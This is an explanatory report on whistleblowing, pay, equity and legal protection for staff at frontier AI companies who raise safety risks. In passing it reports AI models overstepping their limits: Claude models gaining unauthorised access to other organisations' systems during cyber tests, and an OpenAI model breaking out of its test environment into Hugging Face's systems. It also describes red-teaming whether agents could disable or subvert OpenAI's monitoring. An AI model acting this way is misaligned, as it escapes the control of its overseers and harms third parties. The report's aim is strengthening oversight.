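# Pay, workplace culture and legal protection for AI company staff who raise risks

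## What AI company staff can see, and what stands between seeing and acting

Whistleblowing in the AI industry means reporting wrongdoing or danger that one learned of through work at an AI company. A whistleblower may go to a manager or the board, or to a regulator, lawmaker or journalist outside the company. Most of the debate is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some laws define these companies by the computing power they use. Within them, the people most likely to find a danger are risk staff, the employees whose job includes testing AI systems for danger, assessing their effects or overseeing safeguards. An engineer with none of those duties can find one too.

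Governments have few ways to learn what AI company staff know unless the staff tell them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observed that the United States had mostly not made safety tests, audits or incident reports mandatory, and that the people who built a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. California and the European Union have since imposed some reporting duties, but these cover only the information lawmakers thought to ask for.

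### What staff can see

A frontier developer usually has models that the public has never used. Some will be released in a few months. Others stay inside the company, where they do AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models or maintain infrastructure, and there is no standard procedure for reporting on them, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Unreleased models may become more common. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from a model and insiders who leak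 milestones.

Staff see test results before the company decides which ones to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 developers on what they had made public as of 2024. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them. Disclosure rules have tightened since, so the figures may be higher now. An index of published material can't detect tests that were never run, but someone who sat in on the planning may know which ones the company dropped to meet a release date.

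Gaps in monitoring are even harder to see from outside. In July and August 2026, one employee each from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They were outside evaluators, meaning independent people or organisations given access by a company to test its models or safety practices. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the work required access to the internal codebase, the monitor's prompts and configuration, and internal documents, as well as interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. This allowed them to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it, and they found several new vulnerabilities. Their 61-page report went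 to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. Employees who build such a system have much of this access in their daily work.

Access to internal records helps AI company staff find incidents, but they can still miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026. The company had the record all along but recognised the incident only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the company found nothing else as severe.

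Companies have sound reasons for keeping much of this back. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further set of unintended actions but withheld the names of the affected organisations and some detail of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* raises the concern that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company get a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring away one employee. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help somebody reproduce it. Yet the records that hold trade secrets are largely the ones that oversight needs: *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists internal uses, evaluation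 results and incident reports. A good deal will therefore stay confidential under any sensible arrangement, which makes it important what staff can do with what they know.

### From seeing to acting

Several conditions have to hold before anybody acts on a danger. The company must employ someone competent to recognise it. That person needs access to the model, the logs of its behaviour, and any impact assessment, which is a structured written study, made before or during a system's use, of the harm it could do. Restricting access to a powerful model for security also reduces the number of people who can notice something wrong with it.

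Staff must then be able to bear the consequences of speaking. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, point out that equity makes up a large part of pay at frontier developers. Vested equity consists of shares or share rights that an employee has already earned, while unvested equity is promised but not yet earned. Neither is easy to turn into cash at a private company, and staff may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of their shares on terms the company controls. Contracts can make speaking riskier still. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing the company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. Employees on employer-sponsored visas can also lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed.

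For a concern to lead to action, somebody with the authority to act has to listen. The obvious first step is the internal channel, the company's set procedure for receiving, investigating and answering staff concerns. If nobody there responds, the employee has to go outside the company, to a regulator, lawmaker, outside evaluator or journalist, for example. This is called external disclosure, and it helps only if the recipient can do something. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives reports about AI to have the power to act on them and the technical expertise to judge them. They say the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that no action will follow. They give no figures for that ranking, but it is plausible, because employees who speak up face immediate personal risk and any benefit depends on other people acting.

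The law must also be able to undo punishment. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, lost pay or other punishment for raising a concern, and a protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether the protection works often depends on the standard of proof. A "reasonable belief" standard protects a person who was mistaken but had sound grounds for the concern. Under a "contributing factor" standard, the employee need only show that the report played some part in the punishment. A warning can succeed even if the punishment for giving it is never undone, but colleagues who see this become less likely to raise concerns themselves.

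One missing condition can make the others useless, as a hypothetical case shows. Two weeks before a release, an evaluator finds that the new model will plan an attack on a water utility if the user presents the request as fiction. She is skilled and has the full logs. She also has savings, no restrictive contract, and a state law that would get her job back if she were fired. Her head of safety fully agrees with her memo but cannot delay a release, and the one public agency she could write to has nobody who can read the logs, so the model ships on schedule.

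Either an inside listener or an outside route will do, so they can be counted as one condition. That leaves five conditions: competence, access, affordability, a listener with authority, and punishment that the law can reverse. If each holds with probability 0.8 and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A company that does each thing fairly well would therefore still waste about two warnings in three. Making one condition certain raises the chance only to 0.41, whereas letting one fall to 0.1 lowers it to 0.04. A board with a limited budget should therefore look for the weakest condition before improving a strong one.

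The same arithmetic shows how much the outside route adds. If managers listen half the time, and an outside body acts in 60% of the cases where they do not, the chance that someone listens is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, as above. Without the outside route, that chance falls to 0.5, and the chance for the whole chain falls from 0.33 to about 0.20.

These probabilities are made up, and the most doubtful assumption is that the conditions are independent. A company that hires able risk staff probably listens to them more than most do. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the probability of a warning getting through would be 0.8, not 0.33. But some of the conditions conflict. A generous equity grant, for example, helps recruit a competent person and also gives that person more to lose. In the worst case, the conditions take turns failing, exactly one each time, so no warning gets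 through even though each condition holds 80% of the time.

### Reporting a crime and reporting a danger

Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The comparison with AI is loose, because fraud is illegal by definition. An accountant who finds false invoices can name the offence, and an investigator can read the invoices. Someone who reports a chemical spill can usually point to a permit that the spill violates, and outsiders can test the river water.

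The law treats a report of illegality and a report of danger very differently. To report illegality is to claim that the employer broke a rule. To report danger is to claim that something may cause serious harm, whether or not any rule forbids it. Many existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and California's general statute, the most important one for frontier developers because most of them have their headquarters in the state, is among these. A company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might therefore have broken no law, and the employee who reported it might have had no protection. (SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, narrows the gap for the gravest risks.)

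Bullock and Arnold work through a hypothetical in which a routine evaluation shows that a new model, with some coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could bypass, and misdescribes the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that applies, but nobody can be sure beforehand whether the company's conduct is illegal. An employee who confidentially reported the results to a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired her.

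Something close to this happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model being tested for its hacking abilities broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that an employee who had foreseen the risk and told a government body would have been in an unclear legal position.

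United States law already protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions. But danger is often more a matter of judgement than a breach of a written rule, which makes it hard to decide what a law should cover. Bullock and Arnold, who favour protection, accept that too wide a scope might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. They also expect that reports about highly speculative future harms would probably fall outside even the federal bill they support. This matters because nobody can yet demonstrate some of the worst outcomes that AI researchers worry about, such as losing control of a system. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), written by whistleblower lawyers, criticises narrow definitions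 for a different reason: biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health may never meet a test written for catastrophes.

Someone who reports a danger needs better evidence than someone who reports a crime. In AI, that evidence is technical and secret. It may be test transcripts that take a specialist to interpret, from a model only the company can run. Handing it over is also legally risky. According to LawAI, the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers confidential reports to officials or lawyers about a suspected violation of law, so an employee who suspects a danger but no violation cannot count on it.

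Staff who leave an AI company after raising risks may have few other places to work. Bommasani and colleagues listed the products of eight developers, three of them Chinese, as examples of frontier models in March 2025. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a 2026 bill on the most advanced models, spoke of a "handful of companies" in a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An accountant who leaves one firm on bad terms has thousands of others to try, but a researcher in the United States who wants to keep working on the most capable models has perhaps five or six, and managers there may wonder whether the newcomer will report on their company next. Universities and outside evaluators also hire such people, but seldom offer the same access to models.

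### Events from 2024 to 2026

The public argument began in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to accept non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would cover reports of danger, and in September California's governor signed SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company gave a reason unrelated to her objections, which she denies. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in July OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. In September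 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust, an account they dispute (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The defence bill was still before Congress in early December 2026.

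## Hiring people who can evaluate AI risk

Recognising a danger in an AI system takes several kinds of expertise, and few people have more than one or two of them.

### Skills and posts

Model evaluators design tests of what a model can do and judge whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the test failed to bring it out. Frontier developers usually put them on a "preparedness" team or a "red team", a group that attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses. Security specialists guard the model weights against theft and try to keep a model under test inside its test environment. Biologists judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone make the pathogen, which a software engineer can't tell by reading the answer.

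Social scientists study harms that develop more slowly, such as discrimination or the effect of a chatbot on its users' mental health, and tend to work in policy or societal-impact teams. Auditors check whether safeguards ran as the company recorded. Lawyers work out which findings the company must report, and to whom.

An ordinary firm that buys AI needs someone who can read a supplier's test results and check a hiring tool for bias, though it will seldom test for bioweapons. In *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, Fuelle and Sentinella (2025) found that large companies split such work among several roles, while small ones look for one person who can do it all. About half of AI governance staff sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. These teams are good places to find someone who can turn a statute into a policy, but few of their members are likely to know how to test a model.

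### Headcount, vacancies and pay

Frontier developers seldom say how many risk staff they employ, so outsiders have to rely on job notices and on the safety frameworks in which companies describe how they manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in any detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. The scores rate only the documents, and a company may employ risk staff its framework doesn't mention.

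Fuelle and Sentinella's report on ordinary firms draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Of these, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, which could mean anything from a whole department to one privacy lawyer with an extra duty. Asked about obstacles, 37% said they had too few resources and 35% said the function had no voice at senior levels. Only 10% complained of a lack of board support, so many boards seem to have approved programmes without staffing them. The share citing a shortage of qualified people is 31% in the report's chart but 23.5% in its text. The survey dates from spring 2024, before most of the European Union's AI Act applied, and demand has probably grown since.

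A newer count, GSDC's *AI Risk & Compliance 2026* (2026), reports more than 1,200 open AI risk and compliance jobs in the United States, with a median base salary of $148,000. GSDC promotes professional certificates and says in the same report that recruiters now filter for them, so the number is a rough guide at best.

IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) has better pay figures. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. The table lists the survey's medians alongside some advertised and official rates.

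| Employer | Post | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | $555,000 plus equity | Job notice, December 2025 |
| Technology firms (IAPP) | Technical AI governance | $221,000 (median) | Spring 2025 |
| Technology firms (IAPP) | Legal and compliance | $205,000 (median) | Spring 2025 |
| All sectors (IAPP) | AI governance with no privacy duties | $151,800 (median) | Spring 2025 |
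| UK AI Security Institute | Technical research | £65,000 to £145,000 | Job notices, 2025 |
| US federal government | Top of the general pay scale | $195,200 | 2025 |

OpenAI's post is senior, so comparing its salary with the medians overstates what a typical evaluator earns. Still, people who can evaluate a frontier model can often help to build one, so a company that wants to keep them on risk work has to pay them roughly what it pays its product teams. Governments can't match that, but the British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that early access to models and a public mission make up for some of the difference.

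Public evaluators also need independence. The US testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently had officials there report to it informally. A scientist choosing between a job at the center and one at a company may reasonably ask which employer would interfere less with the results.

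### Does liability make companies hire or hold back?

A risk team's value is harder to show than a product team's, because a product team can point to revenue but nobody can confidently count the harms that a risk team prevented. This puts the risk team's manager at a disadvantage when budgets tighten. In Fuelle and Sentinella's survey, the absence of tangible metrics was the most common difficulty in reporting on AI governance, cited by 61%.

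Companies also have a legal reason not to hire evaluators. An evaluator's memo records that the company knew of a danger, and in American courts punitive damages often depend on what a company knew. In September 2026 *The New York Times* published an account of company emails. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarised the account as saying that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in at Hugging Face and that executives had pressed for faster testing. OpenAI already faces a class action over that break-in. Plaintiffs' lawyers hope to find emails like these, and a company with no evaluators would have fewer of them.

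How strong is this motive? Suppose that an evaluation costs $3 million and that one release in ten has a serious defect. The evaluation finds the defect 60% of the time, and a fix costs $20 million. One unfixed defect in five leads to harm and a lawsuit, which costs the company $500 million if it did not know of the defect and $1.5 billion if it did. The expected costs per release are then:

- Release untested: 0.1 × 0.2 × $500m = $10m.
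- Test, and fix whatever turns up: $3m + (0.06 × $20m) + (0.04 × 0.2 × $500m) = $8.2m.
- Test, and ignore whatever turns up: $3m + (0.06 × 0.2 × $1,500m) + (0.04 × 0.2 × $500m) = $25m.

If managers fix a share *q* of the defects that evaluators find, the expected cost of testing is $25m − $16.8m × *q*. This falls below $10 million only when *q* is above about 0.89. With these invented numbers, a company that expects to fix fewer than about nine in ten findings is financially better off not testing. So when executives or their lawyers object that an evaluation would "create a record", a board should ask how many earlier findings the company left unfixed.

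The law could reverse the incentive in this example. Courts already judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have known, so ignorance is at best a partial defence. If they treated failing to test as harshly as ignoring test results, releasing without testing would have an expected cost of $30 million, and testing would be cheaper even for a company that fixed nothing.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, disagrees with the lawyers who fear a paper trail. He argues that robust liability, together with regulation, would reduce the harm. The evidence that liability makes firms hire evaluators is indirect. In Fuelle and Sentinella's survey, nearly 90% of the organisations that used AI were working on AI governance, compared with 30% of those that did not, but the survey cannot separate the effect of new laws from the effect of having AI to govern. Legal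 uncertainty may also weaken the effect of liability. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a company that cannot predict its liability will find it hard to say how many evaluators it would take to reduce it.

Disclosure duties have mixed effects on hiring. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives companies a reason to hire people who can write the framework and make sure the company follows it. But it also gives them a reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, though they say this may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled. The fines are also too small to justify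 much hiring by themselves. OpenAI, for example, was seeking funds in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The data protection officer as a precedent

A more direct method is to require companies to appoint someone. The European Union did this for personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation must have a data protection officer if it is a public authority (except for courts doing judicial work), or if its core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale or large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health or criminal records. This covers a hospital but not a corner shop with a customer list.

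The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, though the regulation requires no specific degree or certificate. An outside contractor can hold the post, and a group of companies can share one officer. The employer must provide resources and access to the data and processing operations, and must involve the officer early in any issue concerning personal data. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and can't hold another role that creates a conflict of interest, such as deciding what the company does with the data.

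When a company plans high-risk processing, it must carry out an impact assessment and seek the officer's advice on it. Managers may overrule that advice, but they know the regulator may later ask about it, because the officer is also the regulator's contact point inside the company.

The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing these tasks, but it can give some other reason. Germany narrowed this gap by allowing dismissal only for serious cause. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its officer in 2018, saying it was outsourcing the function. The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2022 that countries may give this stronger protection as long as it does not undermine the regulation's aims.

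The rule succeeded in getting officers appointed. The IAPP estimated in May 2019 that about 500,000 organisations had registered one within a year. It is harder to establish whether the officers are effective. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities questioned organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed and took no instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, too little expertise, conflicting roles or no regular line to top management, and that some organisations had failed to appoint an officer. Because respondents were answering a regulator, they had a reason to describe their own arrangements favourably, and their answers do not show whether fewer people came to harm.

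A mandatory post also does not protect the team around it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found in its 2026 *State of Privacy* survey that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. About 47% of respondents said that technical roles were understaffed, compared with 37% for legal and compliance roles. The survey is not confined to Europe, but it suggests that a company required to have an AI risk officer might respond to a budget cut by keeping the post and laying off the testers.

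A data protection officer checks conduct against a long written regulation, but an AI risk officer modelled on that role would often have to object to something dangerous that breaks no rule. A ban on dismissing the officer "for performing the job" would protect such objections only if the job description covered danger as well as compliance.

### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a staffing requirement in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team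 that checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers.

The dates were announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

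Four weeks is too short to recruit many specialists, so most of the internal teams will probably be made up of existing employees. In September the team's task was to check other people's controls, an audit function that requires some independence from the staff being checked. In the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are "to monitor model safety", and a company could provide such a team by renaming one it already has. The published deadlines set no minimum size, qualifications or budget. Six companies will also be looking for auditors in the same month, and the few organisations able to do the work recruit from the same small pool as the companies.

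The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) argues that a company under such a regime shares only what it wants to. Its main example is OpenAI's disputed dismissal of the three safety researchers two days after the signing. One of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator, and OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information. Turner, Scorah and Koch are not neutral, since they support AI whistleblowers for a living, but their example is relevant to hiring because a capable evaluator will hesitate to take a job they might lose for talking to an auditor.

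Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies signed the Accord, both described it as a start, and its text leaves room for later laws. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended working with the companies rather than regulating them. Trump's argument has some force, given what governments pay their staff, but it supports giving auditors deep access at least as well as it supports self-policing. Speed is a better argument, since the companies accepted dates within ten weeks of signing, while Congress has yet to pass a law on the subject. The auditors' findings, and whether anyone outside the company reads them, will show whether the Accord was worth making.

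### Judging whether a company has enough risk staff

Evaluator days per release is a more useful measure than headcount alone, because releases differ in number and timing. Suppose a company has six releases a year and 12 evaluators, who each work 220 days a year and spend 60% of their time on pre-release testing. That gives 12 × 220 × 0.6 = 1,584 evaluator days, or 264 per release. But if the evaluators receive the final version of a model only ten working days before launch, they can spend at most 12 × 10 = 120 days on it.

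For comparison, two people spent three weeks on the outside test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, or about 30 evaluator days for a single safeguard. Five subjects at that depth would take 150 days. The company in the example has enough evaluators for the year as a whole but too few in the weeks before launch, so it should give them the model earlier or launch later.

Evaluator days measure only human work, and AI tools now do much of the routine testing. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which would have taken one person about 19,000 working days at a minute per transcript. So a board should also ask who tests the tools and how many known incidents the tools miss.

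Seniority is easy to check from an organisation chart. If the most senior risk employee ranks two levels below the head of product, the chief executive will hear the product team's version of disputes. The number of evaluators who have taken a model through testing before also matters, since a team of recent graduates may miss what an experienced colleague would notice. The best evidence of access is a log of the dates on which evaluators received each model version and its test records. A company that cannot produce this log probably gave access late or informally.

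Turnover on a risk team should be compared with turnover in the rest of the company, because AI staff change jobs often. In the IAPP's survey, 71% of respondents said they would move for a pay rise, so a resignation may not be a protest. Four departures in a year from a team of 12 are a warning sign if product teams lost one person in ten. Changes of team leader deserve separate attention. OpenAI, for example, moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, less than a year after announcing the team.

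Some companies have closed entire teams working on AI safety or ethics. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in 2022 and eliminated it in 2023. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023.

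Companies usually say they are moving the staff into product groups, where they can influence decisions earlier. This can be true. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and most of Meta's team went to work on generative AI. But a person who moves into a product group gets a manager whose targets depend on releasing products, and may soon be doing product work. To tell a reorganisation from a cut, a board can ask for the names of everyone on the old team, then check six months later how many still spend most of their time on risk and who now does the work of those who don't.

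## Setting pay, equity and rewards for reporting

Frontier developers pay staff in salary and equity, and sometimes add a cash bonus. The equity terms largely determine how much an employee risks by raising a concern.

### From grant to cash

A typical share grant in the American technology industry vests over four years. An employee with a $4 million grant earns about $1 million of shares a year, so someone who leaves after 30 months keeps $2.5 million and forfeits $1.5 million. Many companies have a "cliff", traditionally a year, before any shares vest. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in 2025 and later dropped it, reportedly so that new staff would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

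Some grants are options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. People who leave often have only 90 days to use them, and may need a large sum to buy the shares and pay the tax. Other grants are restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares. Private companies often don't deliver the shares until they are listed or sold, so that staff aren't taxed on shares they can't sell. An employee whose units have "vested" may therefore not own any shares yet.

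Shareholders in a private company usually need its consent to sell. Companies have ordinary reasons for requiring it, since they want to know who owns them and buyers ask for financial information that rivals would like to see. Some employees arrange private sales, but tender offers are the main way for staff to raise cash before a listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's share sales. OpenAI has completed a tender offer roughly every ten months since late 2024. Outside investors used to buy the shares, but in the latest sale, completed by August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion worth from current and former staff, under rules it had written.

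Those rules determine who can sell and how much. Fortune (2024) reported that each person could sell up to $10 million of vested stock in the 2024 sale, but current employees had priority over former ones, who could count on selling only $2 million. In the October 2025 sale, the cap was $30 million per person, and about 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached it, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* noted that staff who joined after the launch of ChatGPT had to hold their shares for two years before selling.

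Staff of a listed company can sell their shares on the open market. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is about $44 million each, though early staff probably hold much of the total.

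Anthropic staff can't sell all their shares at once. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the timetable in the company's prospectus. Directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further blocks become available on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest after earnings reports over the following year. A published timetable gives managers less room to single anyone out than a tender offer does. But an evaluator who knows of a serious danger that investors don't may break insider-trading law by selling, so she may have to keep her shares until the company discloses the danger.

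### Where an employer can apply pressure

Dismissal stops vesting, but a manager can also reduce someone's equity without firing them. Companies top up the original grant with "refresher" grants, usually at their own discretion. An employee who gets half the usual refresher after objecting to a launch will find it hard to prove that the objection was the reason.

Exclusion from a share sale can hurt people even after they leave a company. A clawback goes further, because the company takes back equity that has already vested. OpenAI's exit terms once threatened this, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign them even though he risked losing nearly $2 million. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal AI whistleblower bills do not clearly cover clawbacks. Because a court might treat the value of a private company's shares as speculative, Sayidali and colleagues want Congress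 to add a sentence expressly defining clawbacks as retaliation.

A bonus tied to a launch date puts pressure on a whole team, even if no manager threatens anyone. Suppose 30 people will each receive $50,000 if a model ships by the end of the quarter. An evaluator whose finding delays the model past that date costs the team $1.5 million, and she has to keep working with them.

Staff on employer-sponsored visas have little time to recover from a dismissal. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suggests granting foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for witnesses and informants. But a law-enforcement agency has to request the visa, so an employee can't count on getting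 one before she reports.

### The expected cost of a report

An illustrative example puts a figure on the pressure. An employee has $3 million of vested shares that she cannot yet sell and $2 million unvested. She thinks that reporting a danger would carry a 20% chance of dismissal, which would cost her the unvested shares, and a 10% chance that the company would shut her out of sales, which would make the vested ones worthless to her. Her expected loss is:

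(0.2 × $2m) + (0.1 × $3m) = $0.7m

This is the most equity she could expect to lose at those odds. Some of the $2 million might vest before the company acted, and a new employer might replace part of the rest. Being excluded from one sale usually means getting the money later, not losing it. She could even make more by selling later if the share price rose. OpenAI's valuation went from about $500 billion at the October 2025 sale to $852 billion at the next one, though the price per share rose less because the company had issued new shares. Lost salary and legal fees would add to her loss.

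An average also understates the risk to someone who has most of her wealth in one company. If the company would shut her out only after dismissing her, she has a one in ten chance of losing all $5 million. Suppose she also has $500,000 in savings and considers each halving of her wealth equally bad, a common assumption in economics. She would then accept a guaranteed loss of about $1.4 million, twice the expected loss, to avoid that risk.

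### Does equity make staff care about safety?

Equity gives staff some financial reason to speak up, as companies can point out, but in this example the incentive is small. Someone with $5 million in shares loses heavily if a disaster ruins the company, and vesting encourages her to think several years ahead. But suppose the danger has a 2% chance of causing an accident that halves the share price. Her expected loss from staying silent is 0.02 × 0.5 × $5m = $50,000, compared with up to $0.7 million from reporting. Even if a report were certain to prevent the accident, the chance of an accident would have to exceed 28% to outweigh a $0.7 million loss. The share price also reflects only the harm that the company expects to pay for, which may be a small part of what other people suffer.

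Research on other industries gives the companies little support. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that American firms granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. Among these firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the 2008 crisis, and perhaps did worse.

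OpenAI's staff faced a version of this conflict in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, shortly before a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion. In *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor report that three former employees who had planned to sell told them they now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

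Loyalty to Altman and anger at a poorly explained decision were surely part of this, and the board had not cited a specific danger. But staff also had a financial reason to respond as they did. A board that wants to stop a launch on safety grounds should expect its staff to work out what the decision would cost them.

### How the SEC pays for reports

Governments can offset the loss by rewarding people who report. The best-known scheme is run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, paid from a fund financed by offenders' penalties.

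The SEC presumes it will pay the full 30% if it expects that amount to be $5 million or less and nothing counts against the claimant. In other cases it weighs how significant the information was and how much the claimant helped. It can raise an award if the claimant used the company's internal reporting channel, and lower it if they delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

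Whistleblowers who claim an award may well get nothing. One helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but the SEC paid no award because it had collected no money when it issued its final order. In fiscal 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied the claims of 275.

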